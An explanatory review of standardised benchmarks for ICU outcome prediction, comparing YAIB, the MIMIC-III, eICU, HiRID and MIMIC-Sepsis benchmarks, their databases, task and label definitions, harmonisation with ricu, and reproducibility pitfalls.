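# Standardised benchmarks for clinical time-series prediction in intensive care, and how to compare models across tasks and datasets

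## Intensive care data and the prediction problem

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Staff and monitors track these patients far more closely than patients on an ordinary ward, and the hospital's computers store much of the data. Researchers train models on these records to predict whether a patient will die in the unit, whether they will develop sepsis (organ dysfunction due to an infection) or acute kidney injury, and how much longer they will stay. A reliable early warning could give doctors time to act.

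Many papers report that a new model beats the old ones, yet hardly any of these models are used in patient care. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of comparable and reproducible results among the main obstacles. Teams differ on whether to include short stays, and one team's definition of sepsis catches three times as many patients as another's. A higher score can therefore come from a better model or from an easier version of the problem, and readers often cannot tell which. The paper's benchmark, YAIB, is one of several attempts to put such choices into shared code.

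### What an ICU records

Bedside monitors measure heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation continuously, but archives keep these data at a lower resolution. The eICU database, which covers hospitals across the United States, receives monitor values once a minute and stores the median of every five minutes (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Laboratory values such as creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) need a blood sample, so they come hours apart and only when somebody orders the test. Nurses chart urine output and level of consciousness, often hourly. Staff can change drug infusion rates at any moment. They usually record age, sex, height and weight once, at admission.

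If a table of a patient's intensive care data has a row for every five minutes and a column for every variable, most of its cells will be empty. Heart rate has a value in almost every row, but creatinine, if staff measure it every eight hours, has a value in only one row in 96. This is an irregular time series, a set of measurements over time in which different variables are recorded at different intervals.

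The gaps also differ from patient to patient. Pollard and colleagues count monitor readings of heart rate in about 96% of eICU stays, of blood pressure from a catheter in an artery in 23%, and of pressure inside the skull in less than 1%. Yet the few patients with a skull sensor have 1,610 readings each on average, about twice as many as the average patient has for heart rate. Doctors place such a sensor only when they fear for the brain, so a model can infer a good deal about how ill a patient is from the presence of these readings alone. The timing of readings can also be informative. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, plot one patient after a cardiac arrest whose temperature readings are concentrated at the start of the ICU stay, because staff were controlling body temperature then. A model that learns from patterns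 like these partly learns the habits of one hospital, which may not hold at another.

Some gaps come from record-keeping alone. Of the 208 hospitals in eICU, 56 have no entries in the drug infusion table, and about 89% have none in the microbiology results table. At those 56 hospitals, researchers cannot tell from a missing infusion record whether the patient received the drug. Recorded values can also be wrong, because no one checked the monitor readings before they were archived.

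### The open databases

Most hospitals do not share intensive care records, so researchers rely on a few databases that omit names and true dates and are open to those who apply for access. Most are available through PhysioNet, an online repository for medical data, where applicants must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. YAIB supports five of these databases. The table combines YAIB's dataset overview with figures from the databases' own documentation.

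| Database and version | Origin | Admissions from | ICU stays | Finest time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III v1.4 | One hospital, Boston | 2001–2012 | over 60,000 | 1 hour |
| MIMIC-IV v2.2 | The same hospital | 2008–2019 | 73,181 | 1 hour |
| eICU v2.0 | 208 hospitals, USA | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | 5 minutes |
| HiRID v1.1.1 | One hospital, Bern | 2008–2016 | almost 34,000 | 2 minutes |
| AmsterdamUMCdb v1.0.2 | One centre, Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | about 23,000 | up to 1 minute |

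YAIB's overview lists 40,000 stays for MIMIC-III, but this appears to be a count of patients, since Johnson and colleagues report over 40,000 patients and Pollard and colleagues report over 60,000 ICU admissions. The two MIMIC databases also overlap in time. *BOLD*, a dataset of blood-gas and oxygen measurements drawn from several of these sources, comes with a warning that a patient from 2008 to 2012 may appear in both databases under identifiers that cannot be linked. A model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV may therefore be tested on patients from its training data.

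*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the documentation of the current release, defines an ICU stay, the unit of data, as an unbroken period in intensive care. A patient who leaves the unit for a planned procedure and comes back therefore has two stays, and the researcher must decide whether to join them. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) gives every admission a new identifier, so researchers cannot tell which admissions belong to the same person and cannot join them.

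The databases also differ in their patients. In YAIB's figures, 72% of Amsterdam admissions follow surgery, against 34% in MIMIC-IV and 19% in eICU. The median stay is 24 hours in Amsterdam and Bern, 42 hours in eICU and 48 hours in MIMIC-IV. A patient recovering overnight from a planned heart operation poses a different prediction problem from one who arrives with pneumonia, and a model trained mainly on the first kind of patient may do poorly on the second.

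Newer releases have replaced several of these versions. MIMIC-IV v3.1, released in October 2024, holds 94,458 stays and includes data up to 2022, so the datasets behind two MIMIC-IV papers can differ by more than 21,000 stays before any exclusions. YAIB's overview lists v2.2, but its patient groups were built from v2.0, which contained 3,762 stays that MIMIC-IV's maintainers later withdrew to keep as a private test set. Version 3.0 also accidentally changed the codes of some laboratory tests, which v3.1 restored. Scripts that look up tests by code could have missed a test or fetched a different one when run on v3.0.

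*AmsterdamUMCdb* (Elbers, 2026) describes a much larger edition of the Amsterdam database, named Van Gogh, with 78,000 admissions of 65,000 patients from 2003 to 2023. A first version came out at a research event, and Elbers expected the final one in 2026. Philips' *eICU Research Institute* reports a 2023 dataset with admissions from 2020 and 2021, while the public eICU database covers 2014 and 2015, according to PhysioNet. Elbers also lists shared databases from Salzburg, Brazil and Korea. Most published comparisons still rely on results from the older versions.

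### One prediction per stay, or one every hour

Turning a database into a prediction problem requires defining a task. A task consists of a cohort (the stays left after applying the inclusion and exclusion rules), a label (the outcome, derived from the records by a written rule), an observation window (the period of data the model may use) and a prediction time. The label's rule includes the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the outcome may occur.

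In YAIB's ICU mortality task, the model receives the first 24 hours of data and predicts once per stay the probability that the patient will die at any point before leaving the unit. The kidney function task works the same way, but the target is the creatinine level on the second day. Such a prediction resembles the severity scores that ICUs have long computed from the first day's data, and is suited to describing how ill a patient is or comparing groups of patients.

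Sepsis needs repeated predictions, because a doctor wants to know that it is coming and roughly when. The model makes a new prediction every hour, using all the data up to that hour, until sepsis begins or the patient leaves. YAIB also makes repeated predictions for acute kidney injury and remaining length of stay. In *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021), an earlier benchmark on the Bern data, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues predict every five minutes whether the patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours, provided it is not failing already.

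The two designs produce very different data from the same patients. In the Bern benchmark, the training set for death has 10,525 examples, one per stay, while the training set for circulatory failure has 14.12 million. The circulatory failure examples are far from independent, because predictions five minutes apart use nearly the same measurements and long stays supply most of the rows. With hourly predictions, a ten-day stay contributes up to 240 examples, compared with 24 for a one-day stay.

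Outcomes are also rarer when counted by the hour. In YAIB's sepsis cohorts, 4% to 7% of stays meet the sepsis definition, depending on the database, but only about 1% of hours are labelled positive. A model can therefore be good at identifying patients who will develop sepsis and still raise many false alarms for each correct one. Scores for per-stay and hourly prediction do not belong in the same ranking, even when both tasks are called "sepsis prediction".

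### The models and what they take as input

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *b*₀ to *b*ₙ, the prediction is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ)). Each prediction uses a single row of numbers. When the target is a quantity, such as days of stay, YAIB uses the elastic net, a plain weighted sum with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

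Gradient-boosted trees also take one row per prediction. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of thresholds (lactate above 2, age above 70) and assigns a value to each group. Boosting adds up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so the model learns thresholds and combinations of variables from the data. The usual implementation is LightGBM (LGBM).

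To fit a patient's history into a single row, researchers compress it into summary features. YAIB computes the minimum, maximum, mean and count of past measurements for each of its 48 time-varying variables, which makes 192 numbers. Yèche and colleagues compute similar features, but replace the count with the share of past time steps that have a value.

Recurrent networks process the time series itself, one step at a time, and update a list of numbers called the hidden state with each new set of measurements. The two common types are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Both use gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state is kept at each update. The LSTM has more gates and a second, separate memory.

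Temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) slide small learned filters along the time axis. The filter at a given hour covers only that hour and earlier ones, so the prediction uses no future data. Each higher layer spaces its inputs further apart, so a few layers can cover several days.

At each time step, a transformer computes a weight for every step up to that point and takes the weighted average of their contents, an operation called attention. At hour 40 it can use information from hour 3 directly, whereas a recurrent network has to carry that information through all the hours between. Averaging discards the order of events, so each step also needs a code for its position in time.

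All the sequence models take a table with one row per time step and one column per variable. For YAIB's mortality task, the table has 24 hourly rows and 48 columns, mostly laboratory tests and vital signs, plus age, sex, height, weight and markers for missing values. When a paper reports that a transformer beat LightGBM, the two models may have received different information. In the Bern benchmark, the deep networks received the whole history up to each prediction, while the basic version of LightGBM received only the current time step. Yèche and colleagues also ran a version of LightGBM with added summary features, which is a fairer comparison.

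### Where two studies can part ways

A benchmark is a public package of one or more tasks, the code to get from the raw data to a score, and results for some standard models, so that other people can add a model and compare it. A leaderboard is the resulting ranking of models. It may be a web page, but in this field it is more often a results table that each new paper copies and extends by one row, with the best number in bold.

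Such a ranking means something only if every row solved the same problem, and a shared name is no guarantee of that. "Kidney function" in YAIB is a single prediction of creatinine on day two. In the Bern benchmark it is a running prediction of urine output over the next two hours. Two studies can diverge at six stages:

1. Concepts, meaning which raw entries count as a given variable. For urine output, YAIB collects twelve different item codes in MIMIC-IV and reads one ready-made rate in HiRID.
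2. Cohort. YAIB drops stays under six hours from every task, and stays under 30 hours from the mortality task.
3. Label. YAIB counts an infection towards sepsis only if antibiotics continued for at least three days or until death, a condition that other definitions lack.
4. Preprocessing, which includes the time grid, the filling of gaps and the summary features. YAIB works in hourly steps and the Bern benchmark in steps of five minutes.
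5. Training: how researchers divide the patients into training and test sets, and how long they search for good settings for each model.
6. Metric, the number that sums up performance. Most papers report AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it, or AUPRC, which depends heavily on how common the outcome is.

Published studies tend to differ at several of these stages at once. Van de Water and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies on early sepsis prediction, in which the definition of sepsis, the time of prediction and the available variables varied substantially.

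## Choosing a benchmark: what the existing ones fix and what they leave open

Before shared benchmarks existed, each team chose its own patients and described the selection in a few sentences of its paper. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested whether those sentences were enough to find the same patients. They collected 28 papers, containing 38 experiments, that used MIMIC data to predict death. For each experiment they followed the written inclusion rules, extracted the matching patients from MIMIC-III, and compared the cohort's size and death rate with the published figures. They left out two other papers because they could not reproduce the exclusion rules.

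In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap was 11,767 patients, for a paper that reported 10,202 adults with enough clinical notes, where Johnson and colleagues found 21,969 using the same written rules. All of the papers used one hospital's records, so most of these gaps probably come from rules that the papers left out or worded loosely. Many did not state the minimum length of stay, the minimum age for an adult, or how they handled readmissions. Some said they used "medical ICU" patients, which can mean patients in that unit or patients under the care of its doctors, and the two groups differ. Public code would have settled such questions, but only 3 of the 28 papers had any.

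Published and rebuilt cohorts often differed more in death rate than in size. One paper reported that 12.1% of its patients died within a year of leaving hospital, while the rate in the rebuilt cohort was 24.6%. The difference is almost exactly the 12.5% who died in hospital. The paper probably left those patients out without saying so, perhaps because the exclusion seemed obvious. A cohort described in full in a PhD thesis was one of the closest matches by size, with 10,066 patients in the published version and 10,696 in the rebuilt one, but the death rates were 17% and 6%.

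Johnson and colleagues also trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on every rebuilt cohort. They used simple inputs, such as the first, last, lowest and highest heart rate, and did no tuning. The trees equalled or beat the best published score in 82% of the experiments, and logistic regression did so in 64%.

The result is only suggestive evidence that years of elaborate modelling achieved very little, because the plain and the published scores come from different patients. One of the 28 papers was an early version of the MIMIC-III benchmark described below. The plain trees reached an AUROC of 0.94 against its 0.86, but on a rebuilt cohort of 45,493 patients. The mortality task in the benchmark's final version has only 21,139 stays because it leaves out every stay shorter than 48 hours, whereas the rebuilt cohort appears to have kept them. Many of the short-stay patients would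 have died or gone home within the 48 hours of data that the model could read, which makes their outcome much easier to predict.

The comparison also calls for caution because several of the papers used death prediction only as a quick check on a method built for something else, such as grouping similar patients. The plain models also received laboratory results from up to 24 hours before the observation window, which the original models may not have had.

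Four of the experiments give a fairer comparison because they used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a public competition in 2012. On this set, the trees scored 0.846, and the published models scored 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860. Most of the trees' advantage disappeared once the patients were fixed.

### The two MIMIC-III benchmarks

Johnson and colleagues called for open code and public benchmark datasets. Two teams at the University of Southern California built benchmarks on MIMIC-III at about the same time, but the benchmarks differ in their patients, tasks and metrics.

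*Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (Purushotham, Meng and colleagues, 2017) uses only the first ICU admission of each patient over 15, about 35,600 admissions. Models predict death, the patient's diagnosis groups (20 families of billing codes) and the total length of the hospital stay. The five mortality tasks are death in hospital, within two days of entering the ICU, within three days of entering it, within 30 days of leaving hospital, and within a year of leaving. Models receive data from the first 24 or 48 hours, with one of three sets of inputs: 17 cleaned variables from an established severity score, 20 raw variables covering the same quantities, or 135 raw variables.

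The three input sets suit the study's aim of testing whether deep networks need cleaned data, but as a benchmark it leaves many choices to the user. Combining the outcomes, windows and input sets gives 27 versions of death prediction, so a score means little unless the paper reporting it states which version it used.

Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, fixed more. Their preprint had been online since 2017, and in 2021 Yèche and colleagues still knew of no other standardised benchmark on the open ICU databases. It starts from 42,276 stays of 33,798 adults and uses 17 variables. Any hospital admission with more than one ICU stay, or with a transfer between units, is out. This makes it clear which stay an outcome belongs to, but it also removes patients who left the ICU, got worse and came back. The four tasks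 are:

- **In-hospital mortality.** The model reads the first 48 hours and predicts whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. Of the 21,139 stays that last long enough, 13.2% end in death. The main metric is AUROC.
- **Decompensation**, meaning rapid deterioration. Every hour, starting four hours after admission, the model predicts whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. This gives 3.4 million predictions, of which 2.1% are positive. The main metric is again AUROC.
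- **Length of stay.** Every hour, the model predicts the remaining time in the ICU by choosing one of ten ranges: under a day, each single day up to a week, one to two weeks, and longer. The metric is Cohen's linear weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses.
- **Phenotyping.** The model reads the whole stay and decides which of 25 conditions, such as pneumonia or diabetes, the patient had. The metric is the average AUROC over the 25 conditions.

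Two of these tasks, decompensation and phenotyping, are narrower than their names suggest. Harutyunyan and colleagues define decompensation as death within the next 24 hours. They acknowledge that this departs from the word's core meaning, but chose it as the closest proxy with precise labels. A patient who deteriorates badly but survives because doctors intervene therefore counts as a negative. Phenotyping is not a forecasting task, because the model is given the complete record. Its labels come from billing codes without timestamps, so they don't show when a condition began.

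The benchmark also fixes the test set, which contains 15% of the patients (5,070 people). Harutyunyan and colleagues urge researchers to use it as rarely as possible. Purushotham and colleagues instead use five-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the patients into five parts and test on each part in turn, after training on the other four.

### More hospitals and finer time steps

Both of these benchmarks use data from one hospital in Boston. *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani, 2020) applies the four tasks to the eICU database, which covers many hospitals, using 73,718 patients and 20 variables. It keeps the task names but changes some details, predicting length of stay as a number of days and replacing the fixed test set with cross-validation. Its decompensation rate of about 6.5% is a share of patients,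 so it cannot be compared with the MIMIC-III benchmark's 2.1%, which is a share of hourly predictions.

This benchmark's task definitions also leave open whether a prediction may use later data. Its main model is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a record both forwards and backwards. In the published equations, both readings feed into the prediction for each hour, so a prediction for hour 10 can draw on measurements from hour 30. For remaining length of stay, the backward reading could in principle count the rows that are left, which do not exist yet when a real unit needs the prediction. That may be why the model's average error was 0.53 days, against 1.27 days for a simple neural network that does not use the sequence. Anyone who reuses these tasks should make sure that each prediction uses only past data.

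*HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, the Bern benchmark by Yèche and colleagues, focuses instead on dense data and more specific outcomes. It has six tasks on data in five-minute steps. Two tasks require one prediction per stay, after 24 hours: death in the ICU and admission diagnosis group. Only 44% of admissions last longer than 24 hours, which leaves just under 15,000 for these tasks. The other four require predictions throughout the stay: circulatory failure and respiratory failure within the next 12 hours, urine output, and remaining length of stay. The benchmark cuts stays off after a week (2,016 rows) to save computation, which affects fewer than 6% of them.

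The code produces two versions of the prepared data. The first puts the data on the grid but leaves the gaps empty. The second also fills the gaps and scales the variables, so it is ready for the models. A team can therefore start from the first version and try its own way of filling gaps while keeping the benchmark's patients and labels.

### How YAIB divides the work

YAIB extends this kind of separation to the whole experiment, which van de Water and colleagues divide into four steps. The first defines clinical concepts, such as heart rate or creatinine, each with a unit, a plausible range and instructions for finding it in each database. The ricu software package extracts the data.

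The second step selects the cohort and attaches the labels. Since all the databases share a format, one task definition works for all of them. The code also reports how many stays each exclusion rule removes. This step produces three files, which contain the measurements that change over time, the fixed facts such as age, and the outcome. Any hospital that can produce them can use the rest of YAIB on its own records.

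The third step scales the variables, fills the gaps and computes summary features for the models that need them. The fourth trains and scores the models. Two short text files control a run: one specifies the task, and the other specifies the model and the range of settings to search. A researcher can therefore run a new network on every existing task, and a doctor can run every existing model on a new task.

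YAIB has five default tasks: ICU mortality, acute kidney injury, sepsis, kidney function and remaining length of stay. Van de Water and colleagues report scores for six models on each task in four databases, which makes 20 fixed problems. They also compare YAIB with 14 earlier benchmarks and toolkits. Nine of those supported MIMIC-III, and none offered sepsis or acute kidney injury as a task, although a PhysioNet competition had covered sepsis in 2019. The comparison is a useful overview of the field but should be read with some care. For example, it lists Johnson, Pollard and Mark's study as having no public code, but their paper links to the code.

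### Newer and more specialised benchmarks

Researchers have continued to build separate benchmarks since YAIB appeared. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) covers 35,239 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, each followed in four-hour steps from 24 hours before the suspected infection to 72 hours after it. Two of its four tasks use the first six hours of this record to predict death in hospital and length of stay. The other two are rolling predictions of septic shock, and of the need for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), within the next 24 hours.

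Huang and colleagues mainly add treatment data, covering vasopressors, fluids, antibiotics and ventilation. YAIB's default inputs contain no drugs, so when a patient's blood pressure rises, a model using them cannot directly distinguish recovery from the effect of a vasopressor. Adding the treatment data raised the AUROC of Huang and colleagues' LSTM for predicting vasopressor need from 0.78 to 0.91. Some of that gain may be trivial, because the inputs include the current vasopressor dose, and a patient already on the drug is likely to continue needing it for a while. The treatment data made little difference to predicting death in hospital.

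MIMIC-Sepsis cannot replace YAIB's sepsis task, because all of its patients already have sepsis. Its definition is also much broader, since it counts either antibiotics or a positive culture as a sign of infection. YAIB requires a culture in addition to its three-day rule for antibiotics, and it leaves out sepsis that begins before the ICU stay or in its first six hours. Its rules find 3,730 stays with sepsis in the same database, about a ninth as many as MIMIC-Sepsis.

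SurvBench, also from 2025, standardises the preparation of hospital records for survival analysis, in which a model predicts whether and when an event will happen. None of the benchmarks above includes a survival analysis task.

| Benchmark | Data | Tasks | Time of prediction | Test data | Boosted trees among the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purushotham and colleagues | MIMIC-III, first admissions | Death (five versions), 20 diagnosis groups, length of hospital stay | After 24 or 48 hours | Five-fold cross-validation | Only inside an ensemble |
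| Harutyunyan and colleagues | MIMIC-III, 42,276 stays | Death, decompensation, length of stay, 25 conditions | At 48 hours, hourly, or after the stay | Fixed 15% of patients | No |
| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | eICU, 73,718 patients | The same four, with changes | After 24 or 48 hours, or hourly | Five-fold cross-validation | No |
| Yèche and colleagues | HiRID, about 34,000 admissions | Death, diagnosis group, circulatory failure, respiratory failure, urine output, length of stay | At 24 hours, or up to every 5 minutes | Random 15% of patients | Yes |
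| van de Water and colleagues | Four databases | Death, kidney injury, sepsis, creatinine, length of stay | At 24 hours, or hourly | Five-fold cross-validation, five times | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, 35,239 sepsis patients | Death, length of stay, septic shock, vasopressor need | After 6 hours, or rolling | Random 20% | No |

The last column matters because of the results Johnson, Pollard and Mark got with plain trees. Three of the six benchmarks provide no boosted trees, so a new network that beats every published baseline on one of those three may still lose to LightGBM. Researchers proposing such a network need to run LightGBM themselves to find out.

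### One name, several tasks

"Kidney function" is the clearest case of benchmarks using the same name for different prediction problems. It means creatinine in YAIB and urine output in the Bern benchmark. The YAIB target is the median creatinine level on the second day, in milligrams per decilitre, and the task includes only stays of at least 48 hours with a creatinine test on that day.

The Bern target is the average rate of urine output, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. The model makes a prediction exactly two hours before each new urine reading, which gives about 341,000 training examples. YAIB's version, which predicts creatinine, has 7,499 stays in total in HiRID, the same database. Doctors use both quantities to judge the kidneys, and a change in either one can meet the usual definition of acute kidney injury. But a model can predict one well and the other badly,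 and an error in one unit can't be converted into an error in the other. The comparison by van de Water and colleagues still has a single row for kidney function, in which both benchmarks have a tick.

Phenotyping is also defined differently in different benchmarks. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, the model uses data from the complete stay to mark each of 25 conditions as present or absent. In the Bern benchmark, it uses data from the first 24 hours to choose one diagnosis group from a list.

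Even death, which seems to need no definition, varies between the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Death counts if it happens | Data the model reads | Stays or patients left out | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purushotham and colleagues | In hospital (main version) | First 24 or 48 hours | Later admissions of the same patient | 10.5% |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | In hospital | First 48 hours | Under 48 hours | 13.2% |
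| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | In hospital | First 24 or 48 hours | Under 48 hours | 8.4% before the 48-hour rule |
| Yèche and colleagues | In the ICU | First 24 hours | Under 24 hours | 8.4% |
| van de Water and colleagues | In the ICU | First 24 hours | Under 30 hours | 5.5% to 15.8%, by database |
| Huang and colleagues | In hospital | First 6 hours of the sepsis record | Patients without sepsis | 14.5% |

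Many patients' labels depend on whether a benchmark defines mortality as death in the ICU or death in hospital. In the eICU cohort of Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, 6,167 patients died in hospital, 4,575 of them in the ICU. Counting only ICU deaths would relabel about a quarter of the deaths as survivals. Yèche and colleagues included mortality and length of stay partly because the MIMIC-III benchmark had them, but they changed the definition of death, the observation window and the metric for length of stay, so their scores on these tasks should not be ranked with the older ones.

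### Fixed tasks or adjustable ones

The MIMIC-III and Bern benchmarks mostly fix the database, cohort and labels in their code, and the user supplies a model. If two papers use the same code and patients, readers can compare their results, and nobody has to retrain anyone else's model. Van de Water and colleagues acknowledge that an existing benchmark could be enough for someone who only wants to test a new method on a few default tasks from one database.

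They object that researchers rarely leave a benchmark as it is. A team may want to highlight one feature of its model, make a task more realistic for doctors, or satisfy a reviewer who asks for results from a second hospital. Rigid code makes such changes difficult, so researchers end up making them deep in the source, where few readers will notice. Some evidence for this comes from Harutyunyan and colleagues, who list about ten papers that had used their pipeline "fully or partially". A score from a partly used pipeline may not be comparable with the others.

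The claim that researchers often ignore benchmarks altogether has weaker support. Van de Water and colleagues cite a 2019 review for it, but the MIMIC-III benchmark formally appeared that same year, so most of the papers in the review could hardly have used a benchmark.

YAIB lets users change any part of it, provided they publish what they changed. Van de Water and colleagues ask for the concept definitions, the cohort code, any altered preprocessing, the model with its search ranges, and the software versions. They accept that results from papers with different setups will not be comparable, and consider this a small loss because "true apples-to-apples comparisons were inherently rare". Absolute scores are therefore comparable only within a paper, or between papers with the same setup.

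This is a good argument for papers that pose a new clinical question. A hospital that wants to predict kidney injury a day earlier is not helped by comparable scores on a different task. Mistakes in rigid benchmarks also persist, because any correction makes the old scores obsolete. Their data become outdated too. MIMIC-III's data, for example, end in 2012.

This argument is weaker for the many papers that propose a new model and aim to show that it beats older ones. They do not need to change the cohort or the label, and each change could produce, perhaps unintentionally, a version of the task that favours the new model. When van de Water and colleagues tried three definitions of sepsis on MIMIC-IV, the GRU led LightGBM by 3 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) under one definition and by 27 under another. Published code shows which definition a team used, but not how many others the team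 tried first. YAIB also cannot enforce publication, only request it.

A sensible compromise is for a paper to report results on YAIB's default tasks unchanged, so that readers can compare them with other papers, and then to report its own variant of a task as an extra. Every baseline would be retrained on that variant, because scores copied from elsewhere no longer apply. YAIB makes this easier by including the baseline models, but retraining still takes considerable computation. The standard protocol trains each model 25 times per task and database, in addition to the hyperparameter search.

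For a new general-purpose model, YAIB's defaults are probably the best starting point, because they cover several hospitals and include a strong tree baseline. If the method is meant to exploit dense monitoring data, the team should add the Bern benchmark, because YAIB's hourly steps discard most of that detail. The MIMIC-III benchmark is mainly useful for comparison with older papers, and MIMIC-Sepsis suits questions about patients already being treated for sepsis. A team using either of these two should add its own LightGBM baseline.

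## Making the databases speak the same language

YAIB can run one task definition on several databases because an earlier step, harmonisation, gives them the same variables, units and time scale. A mistake in harmonisation carries over into every task. YAIB relies on ricu, an R package, for most of this step. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2021) describe a version of ricu with about 100 variables that covers MIMIC-III, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb.

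The databases record time in different ways. MIMIC-III and HiRID give dates and clock times, shifted at random to protect patients' privacy, while eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb give the time since admission, which AmsterdamUMCdb records in milliseconds. ricu converts all of these to the time since a common starting point, normally ICU admission, and rounds them to a chosen time step. If several values of a numeric variable fall into the same step, it keeps the median by default.

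Some tables are linked to the hospital stay rather than the ICU stay, so ricu also needs the start and end times of both to convert between them. Tests done before ICU admission then get negative times, such as a glucose value at hour −45 in one of Bennett and colleagues' examples. Conversion can't fix records whose times are too imprecise. MIMIC-III's prescriptions have a date but no time, so ricu places them at midday, which can still be half a day off.

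### The concept dictionary

ricu defines each clinical concept as an entry in a text file. The entry for heart rate gives the unit (beats per minute), a plausible range (0 to 300) and, for each database, instructions for finding the values. In eICU, ricu reads a column called "heartrate". In MIMIC-III, it picks the rows with code 211 or 220045 from a table of 330 million rows. Heart rate has two codes because the hospital changed its record system in 2008. A researcher who knew only the newer code would miss seven years of heart rates without getting an error.

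ricu deletes values outside the plausible range. It also compares the unit in the data with the unit in the dictionary, but a mismatch only produces a message, and somebody has to write the conversion. Temperature in MIMIC-III has seven codes, three in Celsius and four in Fahrenheit, and the dictionary attaches a conversion rule to the second group. Other concepts are calculated from simpler ones. The SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems and is part of the usual definition of sepsis, is one of these, so an error in one laboratory test can end up in the sepsis label.

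### Creatinine and urine output

Van de Water and colleagues list the codes that YAIB uses for the two variables behind its kidney injury label:

| Database | Creatinine | Urine output |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 50912 | 226557–226561, 226563–226567, 226584, 227510 |
| eICU | "creatinine" | "Urine", "URINE CATHETER" |
| HiRID | 20000600 | 10020000 (a ready-made rate) |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 6836, 9941, 14216 | 8794, 8796, 8798, 8800, 8803 |

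Creatinine is easy to harmonise because it is a single blood test with one meaning. The main risk is confusing units, since YAIB uses mg/dL and many European laboratories report µmol/L (1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L).

Urine output takes more work, because three of the databases store amounts and HiRID stores a rate. For those three, YAIB divides each amount by the hours since the previous reading, up to a maximum of 24, and divides the first reading by one hour. It then divides the rate by the patient's weight at admission, or by 75 kg if no weight was recorded.

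Both shortcuts can change a label. One criterion for stage 1 kidney injury is urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour for at least six hours. Suppose a 75 kg patient's first reading is 240 ml, collected over eight hours. The true rate is 0.4, which is below the threshold, but YAIB's rule gives 3.2. Or suppose a 100 kg patient with no recorded weight produces 45 ml an hour. The true rate is 0.45, but YAIB calculates 0.6. Any benchmark needs some rule for these cases, but readers can't tell which one was applied if a paper says only that it used "urine output". The list of codes can also vary between users of ricu, because van de Water and colleagues included more Amsterdam codes than ricu's standard dictionary does.

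### Four ways to find a death

ricu's own concept of death means death in hospital, which some of the databases do not record. YAIB needs death in the ICU, so van de Water and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each database:

- In AmsterdamUMCdb, a patient died in the ICU if the destination on leaving is "Overleden", Dutch for "passed away". The time of death is the time of ICU discharge, because the registered date comes from outside the unit and may be imprecise.
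- In eICU, the discharge status of the unit must be "Expired". The time of death is again the time of discharge.
- In HiRID, the discharge status must be "dead". The time of death is the patient's last reading of heart rate or mean arterial pressure.
- MIMIC-IV has only a flag for death at any point in the hospital stay. Van de Water and colleagues therefore looked at the patient's transfers between wards and counted an ICU death if the last ward was an ICU.

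The four rules probably identify nearly the same deaths, but they differ more on the time of death, since staff may enter a discharge some time after the last heartbeat on the monitor. For YAIB's mortality task, which makes one prediction per stay, this timing difference matters only for patients close to the 30-hour minimum. It would matter more for hourly predictions of death within the next day, such as the decompensation task on MIMIC-III, where a shift of three hours changes three labels for every patient who dies. Remaining length of stay has a similar problem, because stays in HiRID end at the last observation, while stays in the other three databases end at the recorded discharge.

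### What the common set leaves out

YAIB's models receive 52 variables: the four fixed ones, 7 vital signs, 39 laboratory tests, the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and urine output. Van de Water and colleagues chose them because all the databases have them for most patients. A model trained on data from Bern can then run on data from Boston without modification, which is the main reason to harmonise.

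The clinicians van de Water and colleagues consulted named five gaps: the Glasgow coma scale (a score for consciousness), intubation, ventilator settings, dialysis and similar treatments, and vasopressors. These describe how much support a patient needs, and an intensive care doctor would ask about them first. Some gaps have causes other than missing data. Although ricu already had concepts for antibiotics and vasopressors, the team left them out of the inputs because YAIB's sepsis label uses them and every task was meant to have the same inputs.

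A comparison on the Bern data gives a rough estimate of how much predictive performance is lost by harmonising databases. Van de Water and colleagues ran their mortality task with the Bern benchmark's 24-hour minimum stay. Their scores were still 1 to 3 points of AUROC and 7 to 15 points of AUPRC below those the Bern benchmark had reported, both on a scale of 100. They think the likely reason is that benchmark's additional predictors, above all drugs. This is plausible, but the Bern benchmark also uses five-minute steps where YAIB uses hourly ones, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

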